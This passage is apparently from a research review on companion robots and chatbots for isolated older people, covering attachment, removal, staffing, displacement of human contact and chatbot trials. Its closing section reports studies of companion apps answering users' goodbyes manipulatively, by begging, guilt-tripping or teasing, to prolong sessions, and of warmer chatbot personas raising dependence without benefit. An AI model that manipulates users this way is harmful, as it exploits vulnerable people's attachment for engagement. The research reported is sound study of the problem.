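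The people who kept the doll were not necessarily the most isolated. Five keepers but no returners had daily contact with a child, and ten of the eleven returners lived alone, compared with 15 of the keepers. Lee and colleagues write that keepers spent more hours alone each day, but their table gives 13 hours for keepers and 19 for returners. The table is more likely to be right, because it fits the living arrangements.

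Mood can also affect how much people use a doll. A woman recovering from depression has more energy to answer its quizzes, so her use rises because she is better. A man whose wife has just died may talk to his doll all day and still score as very lonely, though he would be lonelier without it. Heavy use would appear helpful in a study with many people like her and harmful in one with many like him. Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* describes the company's own study of about 1,230 people living alone, which combined survey answers with data from the dolls. A larger sample makes a correlation more precise, but it doesn't show whether use affects mood or mood affects use. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a doll that speaks often or one that speaks rarely.

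### Strong attachment, and how common it is

Most of the vivid evidence of attachment comes from single cases. Bang Chun-ja, 78, who lives alone in Yongin, told The Star that nothing is harder at her age than being hurt by people, and that she never gets hurt when she is with Hyodol. Ma and Van Trieste's *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* also reports her saying that the doll is better than her daughter, who lives far away. Because both reports feature the same woman, they could be mistaken for two cases. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* quotes an 80-year-old who said that holding the doll felt like having a grandchild, but this is a government page about a doll given out by the government.

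Researchers have described individual cases in more detail. The 84-year-old who comforted her doll after its nightmare had been severely depressed, and her care worker said her face had brightened since it arrived. She answered everything the doll said, even when it interrupted her visitors, though she knew its mouth was stitched and a device inside it did the talking. In Lee and colleagues' study, one widow's family gave the doll their surname and treated it as her youngest son. One husband took the couple's doll to the park in his backpack and sat it on the bench between himself and his wife, who said they had argued less since it came. Their attachment to the doll led them to spend more time outdoors and talk more with each other.

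People can form this kind of bond quickly, even with a robot that doesn't speak like a child. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024) lent the wheeled robot Lovot to five women in Singapore, aged 66 to 72, who lived alone. Each woman kept it for seven days and was then interviewed for 15 to 25 minutes. The women treated it tenderly, like a child, which Tan and colleagues connect with their experience as mothers and grandmothers. The women found its presence comforting and preferred it to a pet. Tan and colleagues conclude that such robots can help alleviate loneliness, but a week is too short to rule out a novelty effect, and they did not measure loneliness before and after. A later Lovot pilot in Singapore, with 15 participants, had no control group.

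Measured rates of attachment and dependence are scarcer and less dramatic. Of the 41 Korean Americans who received a free Hyodol, 24 (59%) still wanted to keep it after four months, but that does not mean they would have been unable to cope without it. Five of the 11 who returned theirs at the end complained about its noise, and four were dissatisfied with the recorded messages. One had adored the doll until the repetition reminded her that it was a robot. A more talkative version built on a language model would remove that reminder, so the rate could be higher for newer dolls.

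Nobody appears to have published what share of Hyodol users are dependent on the doll. Researchers have measured dependence in chatbot users with questionnaires they could adapt for dolls. Until they do, an official distributing 200 dolls can expect some recipients to become very attached, but can't tell whether it will be five or fifty.

### When a robot leaves

When a robot is taken away, researchers can observe how people react instead of relying on their predictions of how they would feel. Even brief removals cause some trouble. A Hyodol goes back to the company for about a week for cleaning, a new battery or a software upgrade, and *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* reports that some strongly attached users are reluctant to send it. Some residents in the Queensland trial were annoyed to lose Paro at the end of a session.

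The best-known study of attachment and deception among older adults is more reassuring. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had residents of two retirement villages meet a robot eight times over four weeks. The robot gave them information, with or without displaying emotions. The residents' questionnaire answers showed low to medium attachment, which did not grow over time, and the emotional displays had no detectable effect on it. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that older adults in such a setting might not become distressed if the robot broke or was taken away.

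That was inferred from attachment scores, without observing people who lost a robot they had lived with. Eight informative sessions are also very different from two years with a doll that says it loves you every evening. Emotional displays showed no effect, which is a reason to doubt that feigned feelings always create attachment, but the robot gave talks and didn't ask anybody to hold its hand. Whether Hyodol's neediness makes people more attached is still unknown, but comparing the current scripts with less needy ones could answer the question.

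Most home trials end with somebody collecting the robot, so they should be a good source of evidence about how people respond to losing one, but researchers rarely follow up afterward. Tan and colleagues interviewed the Singapore women on the eighth day, and none of the four themes they report is about giving Lovot back. The Baycrest trial of ElliQ is an exception, but its results remain unpublished.

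Commercial shutdowns have removed robots from many more homes. Jibo, a tabletop robot with a swivelling head, went on sale in the United States in 2017, and its maker ran out of money the following year. In 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers they relied on would soon be switched off and thanking owners for having them around, and then danced. Jeffrey Van Camp, a reviewer who had a Jibo at home, wrote about it in *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* (Wired, 2019). In Japan, after Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs, owners brought hundreds of them to a Buddhist temple for funerals.

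These cases show that adults can mourn a machine even when they know what it is. They can't be used to estimate how common such grief is, because the owners who wrote articles or held funerals were the ones who cared most, while others presumably put the robot away. Jibo's buyers were also mostly technology enthusiasts and families, who had other company when it stopped working.

### What distress at removal can show

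If a woman cries when a care worker takes her doll away, she was attached to it and, to some degree, dependent on it, but her distress doesn't mean the doll harmed her. People grieve for dogs they had for twelve years, and few wish they had never had the dog. Tan and colleagues cite research that links pets with less loneliness, particularly among older adults who live alone. A person can benefit from a companion and still suffer from losing it, and the suffering may even reflect how much the companion helped.

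To tell a lost benefit from lasting harm, researchers need to know how the woman was before the doll came. Call her loneliness score $L_0$ before it arrives, $L_1$ while she has it and $L_2$ some weeks after it has gone. Suppose that she scores 50 at first and 44 with the doll. If she returns to 50 afterwards, she has lost a benefit of 6 points and is back where she started. If she rises to 56, so that

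$$L_2 - L_0 = 6$$

she is worse off than if she had stayed at 50. One possible reason is that she stopped ringing her friends while she had the doll and now has neither. The change has to be compared with that of similar people who never had a doll, since her health may have declined in the meantime. The timing matters as well. A score taken the day after removal would mostly record fresh grief, while one taken two months later would show whether she had recovered. A planned robot-free week could test for milder effects without taking the doll away for good.

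A user's calm when a robot is taken away doesn't prove that the robot was safe. A man may give back his robot without regret and still have lost touch with his brother during the year he had it. Someone with advanced dementia may be calm because they don't remember the robot.

The comparison with pets has limits. A dog gets its owner out of the house, where she meets the neighbours, but a doll gives her no such reason to go out. Unlike a dog, a robot can also be lost through a commercial or funding decision. When a company closes or a grant runs out, somebody could have foreseen the date and prepared the owner for it.

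### Planned endings

In South Korea, government funding for a Hyodol scheme usually lasts two fiscal years, after which the telecommunication and repair services stop. According to *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, managers can then look for new public money or donations, let people keep a doll that no longer connects or gets updates, or take the dolls back. Most users are too poor to pay the fees themselves.

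Letting people keep the doll is probably the kindest of the cheap options, because much of their attachment is to the soft body they can hold. But the monitoring ends, and the user or her family may still believe that somebody will notice if she falls. Whoever runs the scheme should tell them plainly that nobody is watching any more, and arrange phone calls or visits to replace the monitoring.

Björling and Riek (2022) argue in *Designing for Exit* that designers should plan for a robot's departure when they design it. For a publicly funded doll, that planning could begin with a consent form that states how long the recipient will have the doll, such as two years, so that she can refuse it or accept it knowing that it is temporary. When it signs the contract, the agency could set aside money for the final months so that the ending doesn't depend on later budgets. It could also gradually reduce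 the doll's spoken prompts while a care worker or volunteer calls more often, though no trial has tested whether this is easier for the recipient than removing the doll abruptly.

The doll's story about itself also needs an ending, because a woman who has heard for two years that it waits for her all day may well worry about where it is going. One possible ending is for her to give it to someone else. Of the eleven Korean Americans who returned their dolls, four said that the doll would suit somebody else better, and several donated theirs to people in harder circumstances. Giving the doll to a person who needs it more is very different from having it collected because the funding has ended. Agencies could offer that choice, although they would have to accept a refusal.

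After Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, announced its closure in December 2024, it released software that let owners run the robot from their own computers. A local government could require a company to prepare for closure in advance by giving a third party a copy of the necessary software, to be released if the company closes. Most 85-year-olds could not set up a server, so the welfare institution would have to run it for them. This requirement would also weaken the company's bargaining position when the contract is renewed, because an agency might otherwise pay almost any price to avoid taking dolls away from people who love them.

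An owner's death is the most predictable way for her time with the doll to end. Home-visit care workers currently have the extra task of finding the doll a new recipient. The family may be glad to be rid of it, or may want to keep the doll their mother dressed and named. The owner could settle this in advance by naming a recipient on the consent form. Before the doll goes to anyone else, a care worker should at least clear the owner's name, routines and messages, so that the next person does not hear the previous owner's medication reminders.

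Her interaction records stay on the company's server after the doll is erased, and several people can see them through the app. A welfare worker may also have received recordings about her mood and pain. The company uses voice recordings to train the doll's chatbot, and deleting a recording later does not undo that training. Data protection law offers little help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the dead, though member states can make their own rules. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act defines personal information as information about a living individual.

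The contract therefore has to cover what happens to her records after her death. It could give the company a deadline for deleting them, end everybody's access through the app, and require separate permission for any use of her voice in training. It should also let her decide whether her children may hear the recordings. Some children would treasure their mother's stories about her childhood, but she may have told the doll things about them that she never meant them to hear.

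## Whether robots replace human contact

An older person's attachment to a robot would matter less if she still saw as many people as before. But her relatives may visit or call less because they believe she has company, a care home may give her less staff time, or she may stop looking for company herself.

An engagement objective directly affects only the older person's own choices. A robot that learns to prolong conversations may keep her from phoning a friend, but how often her son visits depends on what he thinks the robot does for her, and a care home's staffing depends largely on its budget. A doll that learns nothing could also lead the son to visit less or the home to cut staff. Limiting the robot's objective would therefore do little to protect her from a son or manager who treats the robot as a substitute for human contact.

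### Why critics expect less contact

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, predicted that robots would reduce human contact for older people in care even if nobody intended it. They point out that carers usually talk to people while washing, dressing and feeding them, and that in many institutions the cleaners provide much of the human contact. A machine that takes over these tasks also removes the conversation, even if it was not designed as a companion.

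Replacing a human cleaner with a robot also removes small chances for an older person to get her own way. If she asks the cleaner to leave the armchair by the window and the cleaner does, another person has taken her wishes seriously. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that a robot could give her that recognition, even if it did as she asked.

The rest of their argument is economic. Robots could let the same staff give better care, or let fewer staff look after the same number of residents. Sparrow and Sparrow expected many managers to cut staff, because staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, which had few ways to raise their income. They thought it naive to believe that carers would simply have more time to talk.

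That prediction is hard to reconcile with another of their views, that robots would struggle to compete on cost with such badly paid workers. If robots save no money, a manager trying to cut costs has no reason to buy them. Both views could be right if homes wait until robots are cheap. A Hyodol already costs little compared with a carer's salary, but it could take over only the conversation and some of the checking.

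*The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* treats the prediction as a slippery-slope argument and replies that critics should also consider what could prevent the predicted outcome. A legal minimum for staffing could do so, though it may be set too low to help. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three nursing-home residents, but its long-stay homes average one for every 1.2. At that average, a home with 60 residents would have about 50 care workers and nurses, many of them part-time, against a minimum of 20.

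Technical progress has made part of the critics' case stronger, because a robot has to hold someone's interest before it can take the place of a friend. In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow thought that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* accepts that any pessimistic forecast of what robots can do may prove wrong, and the people in ElliQ's survey had used their robots for about seven months on average.

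### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of companion robots, including the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, reply that many isolated older people have no company for a robot to displace. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, quotes one that applies this argument to a pandemic, when older adults would otherwise languish alone. It says robots "afford companionship where it is lacking".

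The argument that a robot is better than no carer is strongest for lockdown, when no amount of funding could provide visitors. In ordinary times, whether an older person has visitors depends partly on what governments and charities pay for. Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated this argument and thought that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to no carer misrepresents the choice. They proposed also offering alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer or a larger care budget, to a representative group of older people, who would question both roboticists and critics before voting. An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, adds that care robots brought in for an emergency could become normal and be hard to withdraw.

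Defenders of companion robots compare them with the life a person has now, while critics compare them with the human care she could have if somebody paid for it. A robot may well be better than an empty flat and worse than a weekly visitor. The question could be settled for a particular scheme by comparing how much human contact people have when they have the robot with how much they would have had without it. The difference depends on whether the robot makes visitors less likely to come.

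A pilot in south-west England has this problem, although it uses AI personas in an app instead of robots. Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) reports that a social enterprise and Age UK South Gloucestershire offer the personas to older people alongside a waiting list for human befrienders. Volunteers help people learn the app, so the pilot provides at least some human contact.

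Suppose 100 people are waiting for a befriender and the charity finds one for 40 of them each year. If all 100 get an AI companion and 40 still get a befriender, nobody has lost anything. But if funders decide the waiting list is no longer urgent and only 30 get a befriender, ten people miss out on a weekly visitor they would otherwise have had. All 100 could still truthfully say that the AI companion is better than nothing. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this loss, because the ten people would not know about it.

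Defenders also argue that robots can add human contact by prompting calls or giving people something to talk about. Consistent with this, 56% of surveyed ElliQ users said it helped them connect, though nobody counted their calls. The evidence is better for groups. In the Auckland trial, more care-home residents joined in conversations about Paro than about a live dog. Takahashi, who did fieldwork in a Tokyo nursing home with Paro's inventor, describes a silent common room where people began to talk once Aibo and Paro arrived. These residents were already sitting together and needed only something to talk about, whereas a robot in the flat of someone who gets no visitors also has to bring about the visit.

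### Three robots in one Japanese care home

Japan is the best place to look for effects on staff, because its government has paid for the development and purchase of care robots. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a care home he calls Sakura, which had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. He watched how people worked before, during and after a trial of three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, a Paro and a Pepper.

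Wright found that the robots gave staff more to do and raised the home's costs. He told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that care workers had to clean, store, update and move the machines, and that this work replaced talking to residents and getting to know them. Contact suffered even though the home kept the same staff. Sparrow and Sparrow had feared that robots would reduce contact by leading homes to cut staff.

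The staff disliked Hug, which lifts people, more than either of the other robots. Although over 80% of them reported back pain, they wanted to care with their own hands. One said that Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book about the fieldwork, notes that lifting by robot also left less room for the jokes and gossip that usually go with moving someone. This supports the claim that physical care and company come together. However, residents also lose that company when a care worker leaves the job because of back pain.

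The staff were happier with the robotic vacuum cleaners that Sakura later bought. Sparrow and Sparrow had worried about robot cleaners because some isolated people look forward to seeing the person who cleans. But Sakura's care workers wanted to be rid of hoovering and mopping, so the machines may have given them more time with residents. Whether automating a task reduces residents' human contact depends on who used to do it, whether they talked while doing it, and what they do instead.

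An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) describes a Pepper robot leading an exercise class in a Japanese facility while a human handler beside it did the same movements. With the handler there, the class lost no human contact and the home saved no labour. A home would save money only by removing the handler, and the residents would then lose the person in the room who could see that somebody was struggling.

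Managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought robots told Wright that people largely stopped using them within a few months, and an unused robot does not replace human contact. His account covers one home in detail, and the robots in it are now fairly old. Newer robots may need less looking after, which would add less work for staff but also make it easier to leave residents alone with them.

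### Staffing across 857 nursing homes

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied a much larger sample of 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these homes, 26% had at least one robot. Most of the robots watched over residents or helped to move them:

| Type of robot | Share of homes |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, for instance of whether someone has left their bed or fallen | 14.9% |
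| Help for staff who lift or transfer people | 7.7% |
| Help for residents with moving, bathing or using the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication, meaning comfort and interaction | 2.8% |

Only the last type resembles a companion robot, and about 24 homes (2.8%) had one. The study's results therefore concern monitors and lifting aids and can't establish how Paro or a talking robot affects staffing.

Homes that buy robots may differ from others in how well they are run or how easily they can hire, so a plain comparison could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. A generous subsidy makes a home more likely to buy a robot. If the subsidy has no other connection with staffing, differences in staffing between more and less generous prefectures show the effect of the robots.

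By this method, adopting robots led to about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, while the plain comparison gave 3% to 8% more staff. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring were more willing to buy robots, which would make the plain comparison understate the robots' effect on staffing. That is plausible, but the larger estimates hold only if the subsidies had no other link with staffing. The researchers checked this by comparing labour markets in prefectures with and without subsidies, and found them similar.

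Neither estimate supports the prediction that homes with robots would employ fewer people. But the entire increase came from employees on temporary, flexible or part-time contracts, and the survey did not record hours, so total staff hours may not have risen. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them on such contracts. If those 12 worked 20 hours a week and the other 30 worked 40, the total would be 1,440 hours. A home with 24 workers of each kind would have 48 care workers, or 14% more, but the same total hours. Its residents would have more care workers to get to know and no additional staff time.

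In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Sparrow and Sparrow had predicted that monitoring would replace such visits, though they also thought this might be welcome where visits were intrusive. A resident who is asleep loses nothing if a sensor replaces a nighttime check, but replacing an afternoon visit may take away her only chat before dinner. The 32% figure doesn't distinguish between these kinds of visits or show how large the reduction was.

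*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) gives a more hopeful account of where the saved time goes. The study followed Japanese homes between 2020 and 2022 and found that as robots took on a larger share of certain tasks, care workers put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying or sitting too long in one position. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

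These findings are associations, and well-run homes may both buy robots and take better care of people. Fewer pressure ulcers suggest that staff were turning residents more often or noticing sore skin sooner, but a carer can do both without saying much. The homes with robots also tended to employ fewer experienced full-time workers, according to a report on the research in Experience Life magazine. A resident might then get the same amount of attention from people who know her less well.

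Wright's findings and these surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. He watched a home, Sakura, in its first months with three robots. Staff had to wheel one of them, a lifting machine, to every transfer and run sessions with the other two, Paro and Pepper. A bed sensor stays in place and needs much less attention.

There is less evidence on how companion robots affect staff time. Nurses at the day centre in the early Paro study had less supervising to do while the women had the robot seal, and staff in a Canadian care home left residents alone with a Paro. Both cases freed some staff time, but nobody recorded whether staff spent it with the residents in other ways.

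### The resident who took Paro to her room

The clearest example of someone turning from people to a robot is Ito, a resident of Sakura who had dementia and was fond of animals. As Hundt retells the case from Wright's book, she spent a great deal of time with Paro, wanted to eat with it, took it to her room to be alone with it, and spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the seal was very good for her. Others feared that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her into a world of her own.

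Hundt thinks the staff and Wright may have misread the resident. A common room can be loud and bright, and some people with dementia find that overwhelming. Paro may have soothed her and given her an acceptable reason to leave. Hundt also suggests that a resident like her may have undiagnosed autism. On this view, taking Paro away to make her socialise would remove a comfort for the sake of other people's idea of normal behaviour.

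Hundt offers this as a possibility and has no evidence about Ito herself. Both readings fit the facts, and so does the simpler explanation that her dementia was advancing and she would have spoken less anyway. Further observations would help distinguish these explanations. If she had been just as keen to leave before Paro came, the seal didn't cause her withdrawal. If she came out more when the room was quiet, noise was probably the trouble. If she used to enjoy meals with others and went back to them once the seal was gone, it had probably displaced their company.

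Even if robots replace some human contact, the change isn't necessarily harmful. A woman who spends an hour with a robot instead of at a bingo game she was made to attend has less human contact but may be better off. The loss is more serious if she gives up time with people whose company she enjoyed, or if they stop inviting her.

A talking robot that learned to make the suggestions that people accept could add to a withdrawal like Ito's, because it would stop suggesting that she join the others if she kept refusing. Staff may know that she enjoys herself once she is there, so they can keep inviting her even after ten refusals.

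### Do relatives visit less?

Ethics experts often worry that families will withdraw, but there is little direct evidence of this. Bang Chun-ja said her Hyodol is better than her daughter, but that doesn't show that her daughter calls less than before, since the daughter already lived far away.

If robots reduce human contact, the most likely reason may be their monitoring more than their companionship. A man who rings his mother every evening to check that she has eaten and taken her pills usually hears about her day as well. Once an app tells him that she has done both, he has one less reason to ring. Sparrow and Sparrow raised a similar fear, writing that remote monitoring could let people neglect relationships of trust and concern. But the man might equally enjoy the calls more because he no longer has to nag her.

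Monitoring can also lead to human contact. A Hyodol's false alarms waste a welfare office's time, but an isolated man may be glad of the visits they prompt, and he will get fewer of them if engineers fix the sensor.

### Studies that count human contact

The simplest test is to measure visits, calls and time with staff before and after a robot arrives, and compare the changes with those for similar people without one. Hardly anyone has done this. Hundreds of publications discuss the ethics of these robots, but the review by Satake and colleagues found no study of autonomous talking systems that used a validated measure of social isolation.

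The best exception, the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, found no change in participants' contacts over four weeks, but the uncertainty interval was wide enough to include the loss of a weekly visit, the size of loss that people worry about.

The width of that interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants. To narrow it from about 7.7 contacts either way to 2, researchers would need

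$$68 \times \left(\frac{7.7}{2}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}000$$

participants, if contacts vary as much from person to person as they did in Tokyo. That is beyond most research grants but well within the size of public schemes such as South Korea's. An agency with more applicants than robots could choose the first recipients by lottery and ask everyone about their contacts for a year, long enough for a son's habits to change.

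A single total could still miss changes that matter to the person. Suppose a woman's son used to visit four times a month and now visits twice, while she has two more chats with a neighbour about her robot. Her total hasn't changed, but she may feel the loss of the visits far more than the gain of the chats. Recording who started each contact would also help to identify why contact changed. If her son rings less, he may be relying on the robot, and if she has stopped ringing him, she may be spending her evenings with it instead.

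In care homes, researchers could record how long staff spend with each resident and whether they talk. The trials of Paro already used observers and video, but mainly to study how residents behaved during a session. Observing a 15-minute session can't show whether a care worker who would otherwise have sat with the resident went elsewhere for the rest of the afternoon.

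## Experiments with companion chatbots

ElliQ and the newer Hyodol dolls use large language models to talk, as do companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Satake and colleagues group robots, voice assistants and chatbots together as conversational agents. Chatbots are much easier to experiment on than robots. To test whether a needy companion keeps people talking, a researcher would have to rewrite the scripts of several hundred dolls. One team instead changed a single line of a chatbot's conversation and tested six versions on more than 1,100 people in one day.

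Most participants in these experiments were students or working-age adults, not isolated people in their eighties. A chatbot also has no body, so users can't stroke or dress it, and it can't turn its head when someone comes in.

### Kinds of chatbot and amounts of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

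The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed. An engaging voice, for example, did not make people detectably lonelier or more dependent than text did. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could only compare one kind with another, and it doesn't show that having a chatbot is harmless.

The worrying result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their experimental condition. But the experiment did not randomly assign how much people used it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light users of Hyodol.

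*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a correlation in the opposite direction. People talked to a companion every day for a week, and those who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. The result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, so people who disliked the companion may be missing from the data. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who worked on that study, describes the relief as short-lived in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), because it did not build up from one session to the next. Both correlations could be right. A chat can make an evening less lonely, and the loneliest people may seek that relief most often.

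Two year-long studies have not settled whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection.

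Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This could mean that chatbot use displaces time with people, but the second survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time. The same pattern would appear if people lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot.

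### Wanting more without feeling better

Using engagement as an objective relies on the assumption that people keep wanting what does them good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can want a companion chatbot without benefiting from it. They varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

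They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction. If $h$ is that activity while the model composes a reply and $v$ is the direction of relationship-seeking, the steered model works with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where the researchers set the dose $\lambda$ between −1 and +1. At the top of the range, the chatbot joked, talked about its feelings, claimed experiences it had never had and took a personal interest in the user. At the bottom it was formal and distant. An ordinary instruction to be friendly would have been harder to set at exact levels, and participants could have talked the chatbot out of it.

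The main trial assigned a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and gave some chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

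| Measure | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
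| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |

People enjoyed the warm chatbot less as the weeks passed and felt less understood by it, but were sadder when conversations ended. Over the month, its warmth brought at most a very small average benefit compared with the cool versions. The difference was zero for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) and 0.04 for a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10).

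Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell. In 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that this happened in roughly 25% of people who had a warm chatbot and 21% of those who had a cool one, or one extra case for every 23 people. Among those who also had emotional conversations, they estimate one extra case for every 11.

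The 23% is a poor estimate of how many people become dependent. Participants got the label if two trends in their ratings went in opposite directions, which can happen through small random changes. Much of the sadness also appeared in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and as with Hyodol, this doesn't prove harm. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because random changes should affect both groups alike. It shows that a warmer manner can increase wanting without increasing benefit, at least in some people.

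People found a moderately warm chatbot, at about $\lambda = 0.5$, more engaging than a cold or an effusive one. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked there. A company that adjusted its robot's manner until people found it most engaging would therefore arrive at the version people became most attached to, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Kirk and colleagues put the median language model released in 2025 at 0.28, already well on the warm side.

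Memory mattered less than companies' advertising might suggest, and had no effect on how likeable or engaging people found the chatbot. People who used a warm chatbot without memory still found it more personalised than people who used a cool one did.

The trial fixed people's total time with the chatbot at roughly two to three and a half hours. As with Paro's scheduled sessions, an appealing manner couldn't lead people to use it for longer, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when they can talk for as long as they like.

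### A stranger, word games and two weeks without AI

How much a chatbot helps depends on what people would otherwise do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. A fellow student can also become a friend, which may be the benefit the chatbot lacked.

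Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, which is mild evidence against both rapid harm and rapid benefit.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and did not work longer hours. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

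Surprisingly, the participants hardly used ChatGPT for company. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants wrote that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, which suggests that a tool can displace human contact by being useful. A robot that answers every household question might likewise replace the calls a woman used to make to her sister for advice.

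This experiment is stronger evidence for displacement than the year-long surveys because it randomly assigned people to give up AI. But the effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the others, so the groups may have lost different kinds of people. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depend heavily on it might refuse to do.

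### When users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how apps respond when a user tries to leave. On each of six apps, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two people judged the companions' replies.

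A language model wrote the users' side of the 1,200 conversations that the abstract calls "real farewells". Five of the six apps responded manipulatively to 37% of their 1,000 farewells, ranging from 59% on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%, though the abstract gives 37% for all 1,200. Flourish's results show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but a single app can't prove that its business model is the reason.

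The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults with an average age of 42 talked to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. They received one of six randomly chosen replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

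| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

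All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, and the hint that Jessie had something left to say worked best. The hint made people stay out of curiosity, but they did not enjoy the conversation more. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, it worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15.

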